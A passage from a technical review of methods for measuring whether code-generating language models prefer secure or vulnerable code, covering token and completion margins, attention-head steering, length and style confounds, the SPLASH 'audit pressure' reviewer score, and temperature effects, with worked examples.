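The agreement between these projects is weaker evidence than it looks, because a classifier finds the layer where vulnerable code is easiest to recognise, which may not be the layer that most influences what the model writes. Within layers, Yan and Yao found almost no relation between how well an attention head's activations revealed vulnerable code and the effect of switching that head off.

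To compare layers fairly, a researcher would have to steer each one on the same prompts and record both the margin at the decision point and the vulnerability rate of the finished code. The steering strength should also be scaled to each layer, since typical activation sizes differ. Yan and Yao did this by dividing each component of the vector by its standard deviation, so that a strength of 3 moves the activations by about three standard deviations at any layer. They also tried choosing the layer and strength on separate examples from those used in the final test. Otherwise, the best of 24 layers could look good on 18 prompts by luck.

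## Comparing whole safe and vulnerable completions

A token margin requires two lists of tokens and a position at which to read them. The completion margin requires neither. The researcher takes one prompt and two finished completions, one safe and one vulnerable, and uses teacher forcing to record the probability of every token in each. If completion r has T tokens, its log-likelihood per token after prompt p is

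```
L(r | p) = (log P(r_1 | p) + log P(r_2 | p, r_1) + ... + log P(r_T | p, r_1, ..., r_(T−1))) / T
```

and the margin is

```
completion margin = L(safe | p) − L(vulnerable | p)
```

A positive margin means the model favors the safe completion. The calculation takes one forward pass per completion, because a transformer can score all the tokens of a fixed text at once. Comparing whole completions also works for repairs that add a check, where a token list usually fails.

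*On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) found that the language models of the time rated buggy code as less probable than correct code. This may not hold for vulnerabilities, because a query open to injection usually works, and a model's training data may contain thousands of them.

### How shared tokens dilute the difference

Two of the database calls discussed earlier make a convenient pair:

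```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = %s", (order_id,))
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = %s" % order_id)
```

If every chunk that GPT-2's splitting rule produces is a single token, each call has 19 tokens. The first 13 tokens and their contexts are the same in both calls, so their log-probabilities cancel. The table gives invented log-probabilities for the other six.

| Position | Safe token | Log-probability | Vulnerable token | Log-probability |
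|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | `",` | −1.20 | `"` | −0.51 |
| 15 | `␣(` | −0.05 | `␣%` | −0.05 |
| 16 | `order` | −0.05 | `␣order` | −0.16 |
| 17 | `_` | −0.01 | `_` | −0.01 |
| 18 | `id` | −0.01 | `id` | −0.01 |
| 19 | `,))` | −0.11 | `)` | −0.05 |
| Total | | −1.43 | | −0.79 |

At the decision point, the model is twice as likely to choose the vulnerable token as the safe one, so the pairwise margin is −0.69. The completion margin is −0.64 / 19, or −0.034. If each call came at the end of the same 200-token function, the completion margin would be −0.0032, although the model's preference at the decision point would be unchanged. Completion margins from programs of different lengths are therefore hard to compare.

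Tokens after the decision point also add noise. Even when they are identical in the two programs, their probabilities differ because their contexts differ. Suppose 180 identical tokens follow the call, and their log-probabilities are on average 0.005 higher in the safe version. Together they add 0.9 to the safe side, which outweighs the −0.64 from the query itself and makes the margin positive.

Security repairs are usually small compared with the code around them. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) describes a dataset in which these repairs account for about 9% of a program's tokens on average.

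Training experiments suggest that dilution matters in practice. Some methods train a model to give secure code a higher log-likelihood per token than insecure code, which amounts to raising the completion margin. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) applied one of them to StarCoder2-7B after ordinary training on secure examples. Before this extra stage, static analysers found at least one security issue in 31.6% of the model's programs. Comparing all the tokens left the figure almost unchanged at 32.0%, while comparing only the tokens that differed reduced it to 11.4%. The second version also included a term to preserve general coding ability. Removing that term lowered the figure further, to 8.0%, so the term doesn't explain the gain, though without it the model solved fewer ordinary programming problems.

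*Model See, Model Do?* (2026) restricts its measurement in the same way. It compares buggy and fixed statements after the same preceding lines, and counts only the statement's own tokens. It summarises those tokens' probabilities in several ways, which can rank the two statements differently. Suppose the two tokens of a fix have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the two tokens of the bug have 0.45 each. The mean probability is higher for the fix, at 0.5 against 0.45. The log-likelihood per token is higher for the bug, because the geometric mean of its probabilities is 0.45, against 0.3 for the fix.

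The restriction doesn't work when a repair only adds code, because the vulnerable version then has no tokens of its own. The researcher has to compare the two programs from the decision point onwards, which dilutes the measurement somewhat.

### Switching off attention heads

Yan and Yao have made the most thorough use of the completion margin for security so far. They used it to look for the attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that influence whether the model writes safe code. They took Python tasks from four existing collections and gave each task two prompts, an ordinary one and one that asked for a vulnerability. The model wrote ten programs for each prompt at temperature 1, and CodeQL labelled them.

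This produced 9,342 pairs covering five weaknesses, none of them SQL injection. In 4,260 pairs, both programs came from the same ordinary prompt. The other 5,082 combined a safe program from the ordinary prompt with a vulnerable one that the model had written on request. Yan and Yao included these mixed pairs because the model seldom wrote some of the vulnerabilities without being asked, and used them only in the experiment on heads.

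For each pair, they fed the model both programs after the ordinary prompt and calculated the margin. They then set one head's output to zero at every token of the completion and calculated it again:

```
effect of a head = average over pairs of (margin with the head off − margin with the head on)
```

A negative effect means the head was favouring safe code. This procedure covers the whole program, unlike layer patching at the end of a prompt.

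Yan and Yao also trained a classifier on each head's output to tell safe programs from vulnerable ones. The model has 1,024 heads, and for each weakness they switched off only the 256 with the most accurate classifiers. Among those 256, a head's classifier accuracy was almost unrelated to its effect on the margin. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, stayed between −0.072 and 0.072. For every weakness, the head with the largest effect ranked about 64th or lower by classifier accuracy.

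They then steered the model at the top heads in each ranking and had it write programs for 274 new tasks. The table shows the percentage of programs in which CodeQL found the weakness and the percentage that GPT-4.1 judged correct.

| Weakness | No steering: vulnerable | Correct | Heads chosen by classifier: vulnerable | Correct | Heads chosen by margin: vulnerable | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
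| Path traversal (reaching files outside a permitted folder) | 32.9 | 72.9 | 34.3 | 77.1 | 27.1 | 54.3 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 | 90.2 | 52.9 | 90.2 | 17.6 | 78.4 |
| Code injection | 51.0 | 25.5 | 45.1 | 25.5 | 33.3 | 9.8 |
| Unchecked website certificates | 5.9 | 41.2 | 9.8 | 55.2 | 7.8 | 60.8 |
| Unsafe deserialisation (loading data that can run code) | 64.7 | 58.8 | 23.5 | 70.6 | 19.6 | 54.9 |

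Yan and Yao report that the heads chosen by margin reduced the vulnerability rate by 14.6 percentage points more than those chosen by classifier. That figure matches the average in their table when the certificate weakness is left out. Across all five weaknesses, the average is 12.0 points, and more than half of it comes from cross-site scripting. For unsafe deserialisation, the gap is two programs out of 51.

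This is indirect evidence that the completion margin is related to what a model writes. If the margin reflected only irrelevant differences between the two programs, steering the heads that move it should work no better than steering any others. Yan and Yao say that steering random heads did not reduce vulnerabilities, though they give no figures. For cross-site scripting, steering the heads chosen by margin cut the number of vulnerable programs from 28 to 9 out of 51, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

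The heads chosen by margin also produced fewer correct programs than the classifier's heads in four of the five rows, which weakens the comparison. Yan and Yao account for both results by multiplying the share of programs that are correct by the share with no detected vulnerability. Averaged over the five weaknesses, this score is 42.2% for both ways of choosing heads, compared with 32.3% without steering.

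They also picked the number of heads and the steering strength separately for each entry, using the combined score on the test tasks. For cross-site scripting, the best setting used a strength of 1 for the classifier's heads and 2 for the margin's heads, so some of the difference in vulnerability rates may come from the strength rather than the choice of heads.

The result is also limited because Yan and Yao switched off only the top 256 of 1,024 heads in the classifier ranking for each weakness. A correlation that exists across all 1,024 can disappear within such a narrow range. The heads with the largest effects on the margin may also be among the 768 that were never switched off. For path traversal, no head's classifier reached 65% accuracy, so the ranking used to select the 256 heads may have been mostly noise.

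The margin was more useful when Yan and Yao applied it twice. They repeated the experiment on pairs of safe programs, one correct and one incorrect, to find heads that favour correct code, and then steered both groups of heads at once. With settings chosen on separate pairs, the combined score rose from 40.7% to 75.9% for cross-site scripting and from 20.8% to 94.1% for unsafe deserialisation, but fell from 48.9% to 42.0% for path traversal. They don't report results for steering both groups when a classifier chooses the heads, so the gain may come more from adding the second vector than from using the margin to choose heads.

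Classifiers can also guide steering successfully when used differently. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) trained them on whole layers and added a correction only when the classifier predicted that vulnerable code was likely. They report that this raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's share of secure programs by 8.9%.

### Length, style and names

A completion margin reflects every difference between two programs, most of which have nothing to do with security. The most obvious is length. Suppose a vulnerable function has 40 tokens and a total log-probability of −16, or −0.40 per token. The safe version adds a 20-token check. The first token of the check has a log-probability of −2.5, and the other 19 are predictable once the check has begun, so together they add only −1.5. The safe version therefore has a lower total, −20 over 60 tokens, but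 a higher average, −0.33 per token.

The completion margin is +0.07, which slightly favors the safe version, even though the model is about 55 times as likely to write the vulnerable one. The predictable tokens inside the check raise the safe version's average. Comparing totals avoids this error, but every extra token lowers a total, so a safe program with a long error message would look improbable even if the model nearly always added some kind of check.

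Real security fixes usually make a function longer. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, studied pairs of C and C++ functions from before and after a security fix. The patched function was longer in 87.5% of the pairs. A rule that always calls the shorter function vulnerable would therefore score 0.875 from length alone (another passage of the paper gives 0.91).

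The 68 language models they tested fell far short of that. Each model saw one function at a time and had to say whether it was vulnerable. For 37 of them, the number of pairs they got right was not reliably different from the number they got backwards. Of the 68 models, 64 gave both functions in a pair the same verdict more often than chance would predict. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the verdicts depend on the text the two functions share, which is also a form of dilution. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" from six of the models were no better, ranking the vulnerable function above its patch in 45% to 55% of pairs.

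Style is harder to control than length. GPT-4.1 classified the differences within Yan and Yao's pairs. For each weakness, only 6% to 9% of pairs differed by a single focused change, while 22% to 50% were substantial rewrites. In one pair, both programs accept a product review from a website. The vulnerable one appends the text to a file, while the safe one defines a database table and validates a form. The margin between them depends heavily on whether the model assigns higher probability to code that uses files or code that uses databases.

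Switching off a head while keeping the pair fixed removes some of this problem, since each program's style is the same in both runs. But a head that makes database code more probable would still look like one that promotes safe code.

Names can also distort the margin. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) measured how predictable C code remained after several kinds of edits that preserve its behaviour. Only renaming variables and functions made the code less typical of real programs. If the safe program calls a variable `cust_ref_in` and the vulnerable one calls it `customer`, the unusual name might lower the safe program's log-probability by 5 where it first appears. In a 50-token completion, that lowers the margin by 0.10, while a two-to-one preference at the decision point contributes only about 0.014.

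Even when completions are perfectly matched for length, style and names, one safe completion cannot represent all safe code. Suppose a model writes an injectable query 40% of the time, always in the same form, and splits the other 60% equally between three safe forms. Each safe form has a probability of 20%, so its total log-probability is 0.69 lower than the injectable version's. All three comparisons therefore favor the vulnerable version, although the model writes safe code more often.

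Adding up the probabilities of several safe completions helps, but nobody can list every safe completion. Sampling programs from the model, as Yan and Yao did, finds the forms it uses, but by then the researcher has generated and labelled enough code to estimate the vulnerability rate directly.

### Matched pairs and length controls

Linguists have faced the same problem when testing whether a model prefers grammatical sentences, because a sentence's probability also depends on what it says. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-2 assigned a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People write about one moon far more often than about several, and this difference in frequency outweighed the grammatical error.

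Hu and colleagues' remedy is to compare sentences that convey the same message and differ only in grammar. In these matched pairs, the two models they tested on English gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. When they pooled the sentences and compared grammatical ones with ungrammatical ones at random, none of their five scores had an AUROC above 0.75. Dividing by length helped somewhat.

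Matching also removes most of the effect of rare words. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) built sentence pairs for each of 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, using common, rare and very rare words. The log-probability per word was on average 2.58 lower with the rarest words than with the most common. But the models' accuracy at choosing the grammatical sentence fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points, because the rare words appeared in both sentences of a pair.

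The losses were larger where the contrast depended on the grammar of a particular word, such as whether a verb has a passive form. The closest parallel in code is an obscure database library. Using the same unusual names in both programs should do little harm, but a model trained on few examples of the library's safe function may give it a low probability for that reason alone.

For code, a matched pair should therefore perform the same task with the same names and layout, as Lu and colleagues' cryptography pairs do. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) illustrates this for SQL injection with a parameterised query and a concatenated one written for the same instruction. The difference between the two scores is then more likely to reflect security, because the effect of the shared task cancels. Scoring the same completion under two different instructions would eliminate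 differences in length.

Pairs of equal length are a useful further check, but Cichoń and Dmitruk's results show that they are not enough. They trained classifiers on the activations of 67 models and measured how often each classifier ranked the vulnerable function above its patch:

| Pairs | Number of pairs | Classifier on activations, median | Classifier on word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths within 5% of each other | 564 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
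| Patch removed code, so the vulnerable function is longer | 125 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The classifiers had apparently learned to recognise the kind of code that patches add, such as bounds checks. This would explain why the activations seem to contain information about vulnerability on the pairs of similar length, and why that information nearly disappears on the pairs where the patch removed code.

A completion margin needs the same test, including some pairs in which the safe program is shorter. Such pairs are easy to construct for SQL injection. Under GPT-2's splitting rule, a query that ends in `WHERE id =` needs four more chunks for a question mark and its argument, five for concatenation with apostrophes, and eight for a named placeholder such as `:uid` with its dictionary. If the margin favours the longer program when the concatenated query is compared with each safe version, length is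 the more likely explanation.

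## Reading the probabilities of a reviewer instead of the writer

Token margins and completion margins both use the probabilities a model gives as the writer of the code. A model can also re-read a finished program, and the probabilities it then gives to the same tokens depend on its instructions. *SPLASH*, which Mirza Masfiqur Rahman, Md Ajwad Akil and colleagues published in October 2026, uses the probabilities from re-reading to choose the most secure of several programs and to find the vulnerable line.

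### How little the writer's uncertainty reveals

Rahman, Akil and colleagues assembled 899 programming tasks, each with executable tests for function and security. The prompts don't mention any security requirements. The models wrote 38,774 programs that worked, and 14,495 of those failed a security test. A typical failure is a function that hashes a password with SHA-256 but without a salt, a random value that gives identical passwords different hashes. The function passes its functional tests because it still returns a valid hash.

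| Writer | Tasks | Insecure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|
| 11 open models | 899 | 24% to 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 899 | 21% |
| Two agents built on small Qwen models | 80 | 31% and 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80 | 6% |

They then checked whether the writer was less certain when it wrote insecure code. They measured uncertainty as the average negative log-probability per token, so the difference in uncertainty between a safe and a vulnerable program is a completion margin. Across all the tasks, uncertainty separated insecure programs from secure ones with an AUROC of 0.61. On the 64 tasks from the CWEval benchmark, the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

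Averaging over a whole program causes the same dilution as in a completion margin, so *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) averages only the most uncertain positions, but that may not be enough. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that uncertainty overlapped heavily between programs that passed their functional tests and programs that failed, even when it counted only the most uncertain 10% of positions. Those failures were ordinary bugs, but SPLASH has a similar result for vulnerabilities. The most uncertain statement was the vulnerable one in only 5% of insecure programs, compared with 9% for a random choice.

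Repeated sampling didn't reveal the problem either. Each open model wrote three programs per task at each temperature, so a program had at most two siblings, meaning other programs from the same model, task and temperature. Among the insecure working programs, 86% had only insecure siblings. But a model that wrote insecure code 93% of the time on some task would produce two insecure siblings about 86% of the time. So the figure is compatible with a small chance of safe code, which three samples would usually miss but the probabilities at the decision point could show.

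Siddiq and colleagues found that confidence calculated from token probabilities was also far too high. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini's confidence averaged roughly 95%, but only 14.5% of its programs both worked and resisted attack. Gemini-2.0-Flash's confidence averaged roughly 97%, with a success rate of 16.5%. Siddiq and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to the mismatch between predicting the next token and predicting whether a program is secure. The confidence could still be useful for ranking programs, since subtracting 80 points from every program's confidence would remove most of the error without changing the order. SPLASH's AUROC is better evidence about ranking.

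### What the entropy bound rules out

*SPLASH* also has a mathematical argument against the writer's probabilities. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero bits when one token has all the probability and one bit when two tokens have 50% each. Fix the text so far, and let the model sample a stretch of code. On average, the sampled tokens cannot carry more information about the finished program's security than the total entropy of the choices made in that stretch:

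```
information in the sampled tokens ≤ expected total entropy of the choices
```

If the model continues a query with a question mark 98% of the time and an apostrophe 2% of the time, the entropy of that choice is 0.14 bits. Seeing which token the model picked therefore gives at most 0.14 bits of information about whether the program is secure.

The bound matters only for short or very predictable stretches of code. A 200-token function with an average entropy of 0.05 bits per token has 10 bits in total. A yes-or-no property such as passing a security test has at most one bit of entropy, so the bound rules out nothing in this case.

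SPLASH concludes that a statement written with near-zero entropy reveals almost nothing about security to any function of the writer's token distribution. This goes further than the bound does. The bound applies once the preceding text is fixed, and at that point the model's probabilities are fixed as well. A margin read there has a single value, so it cannot distinguish one sample from another. But a different prompt gives different probabilities, and the bound places no limit on what a margin reveals when it varies between prompts. This invented example shows two prompts with the same entropy:

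| Prompt | Question mark | Apostrophe | Entropy | Pairwise margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.011 bits | +6.91 |
| B | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.011 bits | −6.91 |

Uncertainty is low whenever one token has nearly all the probability, but the sign of the margin depends on which set that token is in. A score based only on uncertainty would be identical for prompts A and B, even though one nearly always leads to a placeholder and the other to a quoted value.

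For a whole completion, low entropy even implies that the prompt is informative. If the total entropy is close to zero, nearly every sample is the same program, so the prompt and the model have already determined whether the code is secure. In the experiments by Sternfeld and colleagues, which come close to this extreme, models wrote code at temperature 0, where the sampling entropy is zero, and three completions of the same original prompt received different test results in only 2 of 324 cases. The classifiers described earlier could still partly predict, from the prompt alone, whether that code would work and be secure. A margin might predict this less well, but the entropy bound is no reason to expect it to fail.

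The bound does limit one use of the margin. If a developer has six programs written from the same prompt, a margin read at the end of that prompt can't show which is safest, because it is the same for all six.

### Whether models recognise what they wrote

Using a reviewer makes sense only if models can recognise vulnerabilities that they still write. Sandoval and colleagues reported that they often can. *SoK* (2026), a survey of secure code generation, calls this mismatch a "knowledge–actuation gap".

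*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) observed the gap in recent coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The agents had to fill in missing parts of real C and C++ projects that contained similar code elsewhere. When asked to review vulnerable code they had written, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked instead to explain why they wrote it that way, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code in the project.

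*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports a similar rate for older models, which flagged 70 of the 89 vulnerable programs they had written. However, it reports no such test on safe programs. One of the models, Mistral Large, flagged all 17 programs it received, as it would if it flagged every program. A useful reviewer has to give safe programs better scores than vulnerable ones, and SPLASH tests this directly.

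### How audit pressure works

Rahman, Akil and colleagues call their measure audit pressure. The reviewing model can be the one that wrote the program or a different one, and it never generates any text. The procedure has six steps:

1. Delete the program's comments but keep its line breaks. Otherwise a comment that claims to prevent an attack could influence the result.
2. Show the model the task and the program, with an instruction to review it for security vulnerabilities and output it unchanged if nothing needs fixing.
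3. Feed the model the same program as its own reply, using teacher forcing, and record the log-probability of every token.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with an instruction to review readability and style.
5. Subtract each token's log-probability under the security instruction from its log-probability under the style instruction, and replace negative results with zero.
6. Add up the results for each statement. The highest statement score is the score of the whole program.

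```
audit pressure of a token = max(0, log p(token | style review) − log p(token | security review))
```

The program is already in the prompt, so the model can copy it, and most tokens get a high probability under both instructions. The probability drops where the model would start to write something else. A drop under both instructions may only mean the code is untidy, and the subtraction removes most of that effect.

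In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-Coder wrote a calculator that passes the user's text to `eval`, a Python function that can run arbitrary code. The program tries to block dangerous input with a list of forbidden words, and the writer's uncertainty was highest on the line with that list. Audit pressure was highest on the line with `eval`. Under the style instruction, the reviewing model gave the program's next token after `eval` a probability of 51%. Under the security instruction, it gave that token less than 1%, and gave 74% to a token that would begin a call to a safe parser. The difference in log-probability is more than 3.9.

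Without the zeros in step 5, the sum over all tokens would be the program's log-likelihood under the style instruction minus its log-likelihood under the security instruction. This is like a completion margin, except that the prompt changes and the completion stays the same, so differences in length, names and style between two programs matter much less.

*Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar contrast to find personal information in training data. It compares each token's log-probability under an instruction to keep such information with its log-probability under an instruction to remove it. For insecure code, it combines a measure of how the prompt changed the probabilities with the average improbability of each line, and this ranked 800 programs with an AUROC of 0.66. Improbability alone detected inserted lines of useless code with an AUROC of 0.99,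 but the paper warns that this doesn't show it can find subtle insecure code that is likely in its context.

### A three-line example

This program reads a table name from a web request and joins it to a query:

```python
table = request.args["table"]
sql = "SELECT * FROM " + table + " WHERE id = ?"
rows = db.execute(sql, (order_id,)).fetchall()
```

An attacker can inject code into the query through `table` because the function doesn't check it against a list of permitted names. That check belongs between the first and second lines. The table gives invented probabilities for six tokens. All the other tokens have the same probability under both instructions.

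| Line | Token | Style review | Security review | Difference | Audit pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `table` | 90% | 88% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | `request` | 80% | 95% | −0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | `sql` | 85% | 10% | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 2 | `table` | 90% | 60% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | `rows` | 70% | 80% | −0.13 | 0 |
| 3 | `order` | 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The statement scores are 0.02, 2.55 and 0.05, so the program's score is 2.55 and the second line is the one to inspect.

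Most of that score comes from the harmless name `sql`. Under the security instruction, the model puts most of the probability at that position on `if`, which would begin the missing check. Teacher forcing makes it continue with `sql` instead, and the low probability of `sql` shows that something should have come first. A missing check therefore raises the score of the line after the gap. It can also affect the score of the line break or indentation just before that line, so SPLASH assigns each token to the statement containing the first visible character at or after the token's start.

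If a second candidate checked the table name, `sql` would have nearly the same probability under both instructions. The candidate's highest statement score might be 0.3, and SPLASH would choose it over the first program.

The scores have an interpretation as probabilities under one assumption. Suppose that, at each token, the security instruction leads the model to start an edit for every reason that the style instruction would, and also, independently, for security reasons with probability λ. Then

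```
p(token | security review) = p(token | style review) × (1 − λ)
audit pressure = −log(1 − λ)
```

The probability that a security repair starts in a given statement, if none has started earlier, is then 1 − exp(−score). For the second line, this is about 92%.

The negative differences on lines 1 and 3 show that the assumption is only approximate. For example, a style reviewer might rename `rows`, while a security reviewer would leave it alone. Replacing the negative values with zero treats these tokens as having no security problem. But if a vulnerable line also has poor style, the style instruction lowers its tokens' probabilities too, and the subtraction understates the vulnerability. The 92% is therefore only a rough guide.

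Scoring a program by its highest-scoring statement instead of its total avoids a bias against long programs. Because step 5 removes negative values, random noise can only add to a total. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per token, a perfectly secure program of 100 tokens has an expected total of 4.0, and one of 300 tokens has 12.0. Using totals would therefore penalise secure programs, which are often longer. If the two programs have 10 and 30 statements of at most 15 tokens each, their expected highest statement scores are at most about 1.4 and 1.6.

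### Choosing between candidates

Rahman, Akil and colleagues tested the method on mixed pools. Each pool contained the working programs that one open model had written for one task, including at least one secure and one insecure program. The fixed reviewer was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model that runs on a single consumer graphics card.

| Way of choosing | Secure choices |
|---|---|
| Random | 54.0% |
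| Fewest warnings from static analysers | 55.7% |
| Lowest uncertainty of the writer | 64.7% |
| Audit pressure, each model reviewing its own code | 67.5% |
| Yes/no verdict from the fixed reviewer | 74.2% |
| Audit pressure from the fixed reviewer | 74.3% |

A breakdown by model in the same paper gives 53% for random choice and 60% for uncertainty, so uncertainty beats chance by somewhere between 7 and 11 percentage points. Audit pressure gains about 20 points on either set of figures. It gained 19.9 points on the 30% of tasks that the researchers held out while designing the method.

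There were only 1,305 mixed pools, compared with 9,889 combinations of an open model and a task. For the great majority of combinations, the model wrote no working program, or its working programs were all secure or all insecure, so no method of choosing a program could have helped.

The yes/no verdict is much simpler than audit pressure. The researchers ask the reviewing model whether the program contains a vulnerability, and read the probabilities of the two possible answers:

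```
verdict = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))
```

This is the pairwise token margin between "Yes" and "No", converted to a share. It avoids the main difficulties of a margin for code because the two tokens have fixed meanings and the instruction tells the model to answer with one of them immediately. It also needs one forward pass instead of two. There is little reason to use anything more complicated for choosing a program, but the verdict doesn't show which line to repair.

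Reading a reviewer's probabilities may also work less well on other code. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's study of real C and C++ functions, the same method did about as well as guessing with six models. In SPLASH, 91% of the programs come from one benchmark's Python tasks, and the candidates may differ more obviously than a function and its patched version do.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, did not choose better than audit pressure. On a sample of 148 tasks, it picked a secure program in 68.0% of mixed pools, compared with 76.7% for audit pressure, though the confidence intervals overlap. The comparison may be unfair to GPT-5.6 Sol, which listed the vulnerable lines in each program without ranking them. It might have done better if asked directly which candidate was safest.

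Self-review was unreliable. It beat the writer's uncertainty for eight of the 11 open models but did worse for the other three:

| Model | Random | Writer's uncertainty | Self-review | Fixed reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 56% | 66% | 50% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 54% | 64% | 57% | 68% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 50% | 67% | 58% | 68% |

The smallest model's reviews were worse than choosing at random. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) describes a related problem with models that write their own security hints. Weaker models write weaker hints, and no model can write a hint about a vulnerability it doesn't recognise. Size doesn't fully explain the results, however. The older DeepSeek-Coder has 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 16 billion for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, yet it chose a secure program 64% of the time by self-review and only 52% by uncertainty.

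### Finding the vulnerable line

Audit pressure from the fixed reviewer ranked the vulnerable statement first in 58% of 4,091 insecure programs and in the top three in 85%. A random order would put it first in 9%. The first-place rate fell from 98% in programs of three to six statements to 29% in programs of 36 or more, where chance is about 3%. It was also much lower for GPT-4.1-mini's code, at 24%. GPT-5.6 Sol found the right statement in 70% of the programs in its sample, compared with 54% for audit pressure.

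These figures depend on how Rahman, Akil and colleagues decided which statement was vulnerable. A security test can show that a program is insecure but not where the flaw is, so they labelled the statement where a static analyser warned of the relevant kind of weakness. The analysers gave such a warning for only 15% of the insecure working programs, so the evaluation leaves out most flaws. They also gave one for 12% of the secure programs. Some labels may therefore mark a harmless line in a program that is insecure for another reason.

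Static analysers are best at spotting dangerous code, such as a call to `eval`, and poor at noticing when something is missing. In Blain and Noiseux's experiment, six such tools together missed 88 of 90 flaws that a mathematical solver had proved, most of them in C programs that allocate memory without first checking for overflow. Blain and Noiseux founded the company whose analyser found these flaws, but tools that look for dangerous patterns could plausibly miss an absent check. The 58% is therefore mainly evidence about visible flaws, and only weak evidence about whether audit pressure finds missing checks.

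A second test, which needed no analyser, used 808 pairs of insecure and secure programs from a benchmark. It counted a line as vulnerable if the secure version replaced or deleted it. Ranking lines by audit pressure put a vulnerable line first in 77% of the pairs, against 27% for a random order. But a repair that only adds a check doesn't replace or delete any lines, so this test also provides little evidence about missing checks.

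### Why scores from different tasks are hard to compare

Whether a working program was insecure depended far more on the task (57% of the variance) than on the model that wrote it (6%). The kind of weakness a task tested for was enough on its own to predict insecure programs with an AUROC of 0.77, better than the writer's uncertainty did.

Choosing between programs for the same task avoids this problem. If a task raises every candidate's score by 2, the same candidate still has the lowest score. Within tasks, audit pressure ranked programs better than chance for 16 of the 17 kinds of weakness that had at least 25 tasks.

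The ranking could reverse between tasks. For programs that should verify a digital signature, the AUROC was 0.18 for audit pressure and 0.09 for the yes/no verdict, so the secure programs usually scored worse on both. The verdict's AUROC was also low, at 0.16, for programs that should limit their use of memory or other resources. In 98% of those tasks, the security test checked a limit that was not in the prompt, so a reviewer had no way to know what the test required.

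A researcher therefore can't substitute average audit pressure for the vulnerability rate when models have worked on different tasks. A model with an average score of 1 on one set of tasks may write vulnerable programs more often than a model with an average score of 2 on another set.

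## Testing a margin against the code a model generates

A useful margin should predict the vulnerability rate across many prompts, with lower margins on prompts where the model writes vulnerable code more often. Among programs written for the same task, it should also be lower for the vulnerable ones. None of the studies named so far reports either result for a token margin read while a model is writing code. Dubovikov measured the margin in one experiment and the share of safe programs in another, but didn't compare them. SPLASH came closest, but it tested the generating model's uncertainty over a whole program, which doesn't distinguish a confident safe choice from a confident unsafe one.

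A margin can predict which tasks produce more vulnerable code without predicting which programs within a task are vulnerable. Suppose the margin is −3 for every program on a task where 90% of programs are vulnerable, and +3 for every program on a task where 10% are. If the tasks have equally many programs, pooling them gives an AUROC of 0.90, the same as scoring each program only by its task. Within each task the AUROC is 0.5, because every program has the same margin.

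An accurate margin can still have a within-task AUROC of 0.5. If every completion has the same text before the decision point, the margin there has the same value for all of them and can't rank them. In the earlier example, the model opens a query as an f-string 60% of the time, inserts the variable directly in 95% of those cases, and joins it to a plain string in 30% of the others. A perfectly accurate margin, read inside the string, would have an AUROC of 0.86. If the model always opened a plain string, the same margin would have an AUROC of 0.5, even though its prediction of 30% would be correct. The AUROC therefore measures how well the margin helps to choose between programs, while comparing predicted with observed rates shows whether its values are correct.

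### The effect of temperature and decoding

A single margin corresponds to different vulnerability rates under different decoding settings. For one safe and one unsafe token, the unsafe token's share of the choices between them at temperature τ is

```
unsafe share = 1 / (1 + exp(margin / τ))
```

If the safe token has a probability of 0.5 and the unsafe token 0.2, the margin is 0.92. The table shows the unsafe share for that margin and two others.

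| Margin | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.4 | Temperature 0.2 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2.00 | 12% | 0.7% | 0.005% | 0% |
| +0.92 | 29% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| −0.92 | 71% | 91% | 99% | 100% |

At low temperatures, the rate is close to a step function of the margin, so most prompts have a rate near 0% or 100%. A test at temperature 0.2 therefore mainly checks whether the margin has the right sign. Temperature 1 is better for checking its size.

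The formula doesn't work for a margin summed over several tokens. In the earlier example, with one safe token at 0.3 and six unsafe tokens at 0.1 each, the summed margin is −0.69. At temperature 0.2, the formula gives an unsafe share of 97%, but the true share is 2.4%, because a low temperature shifts probability toward the most likely token, which is safe. The correct calculation raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ before adding, so the researcher has to save the probability of every listed token.

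Temperature also affects the choices that lead to a decision point. At temperature 0.2, the model in the f-string example opens an f-string 88% of the time instead of 60%, and then almost always inserts the variable directly. The vulnerable share of its programs rises from 69% to 89%, even though it now writes vulnerable code much less often after opening a plain string.

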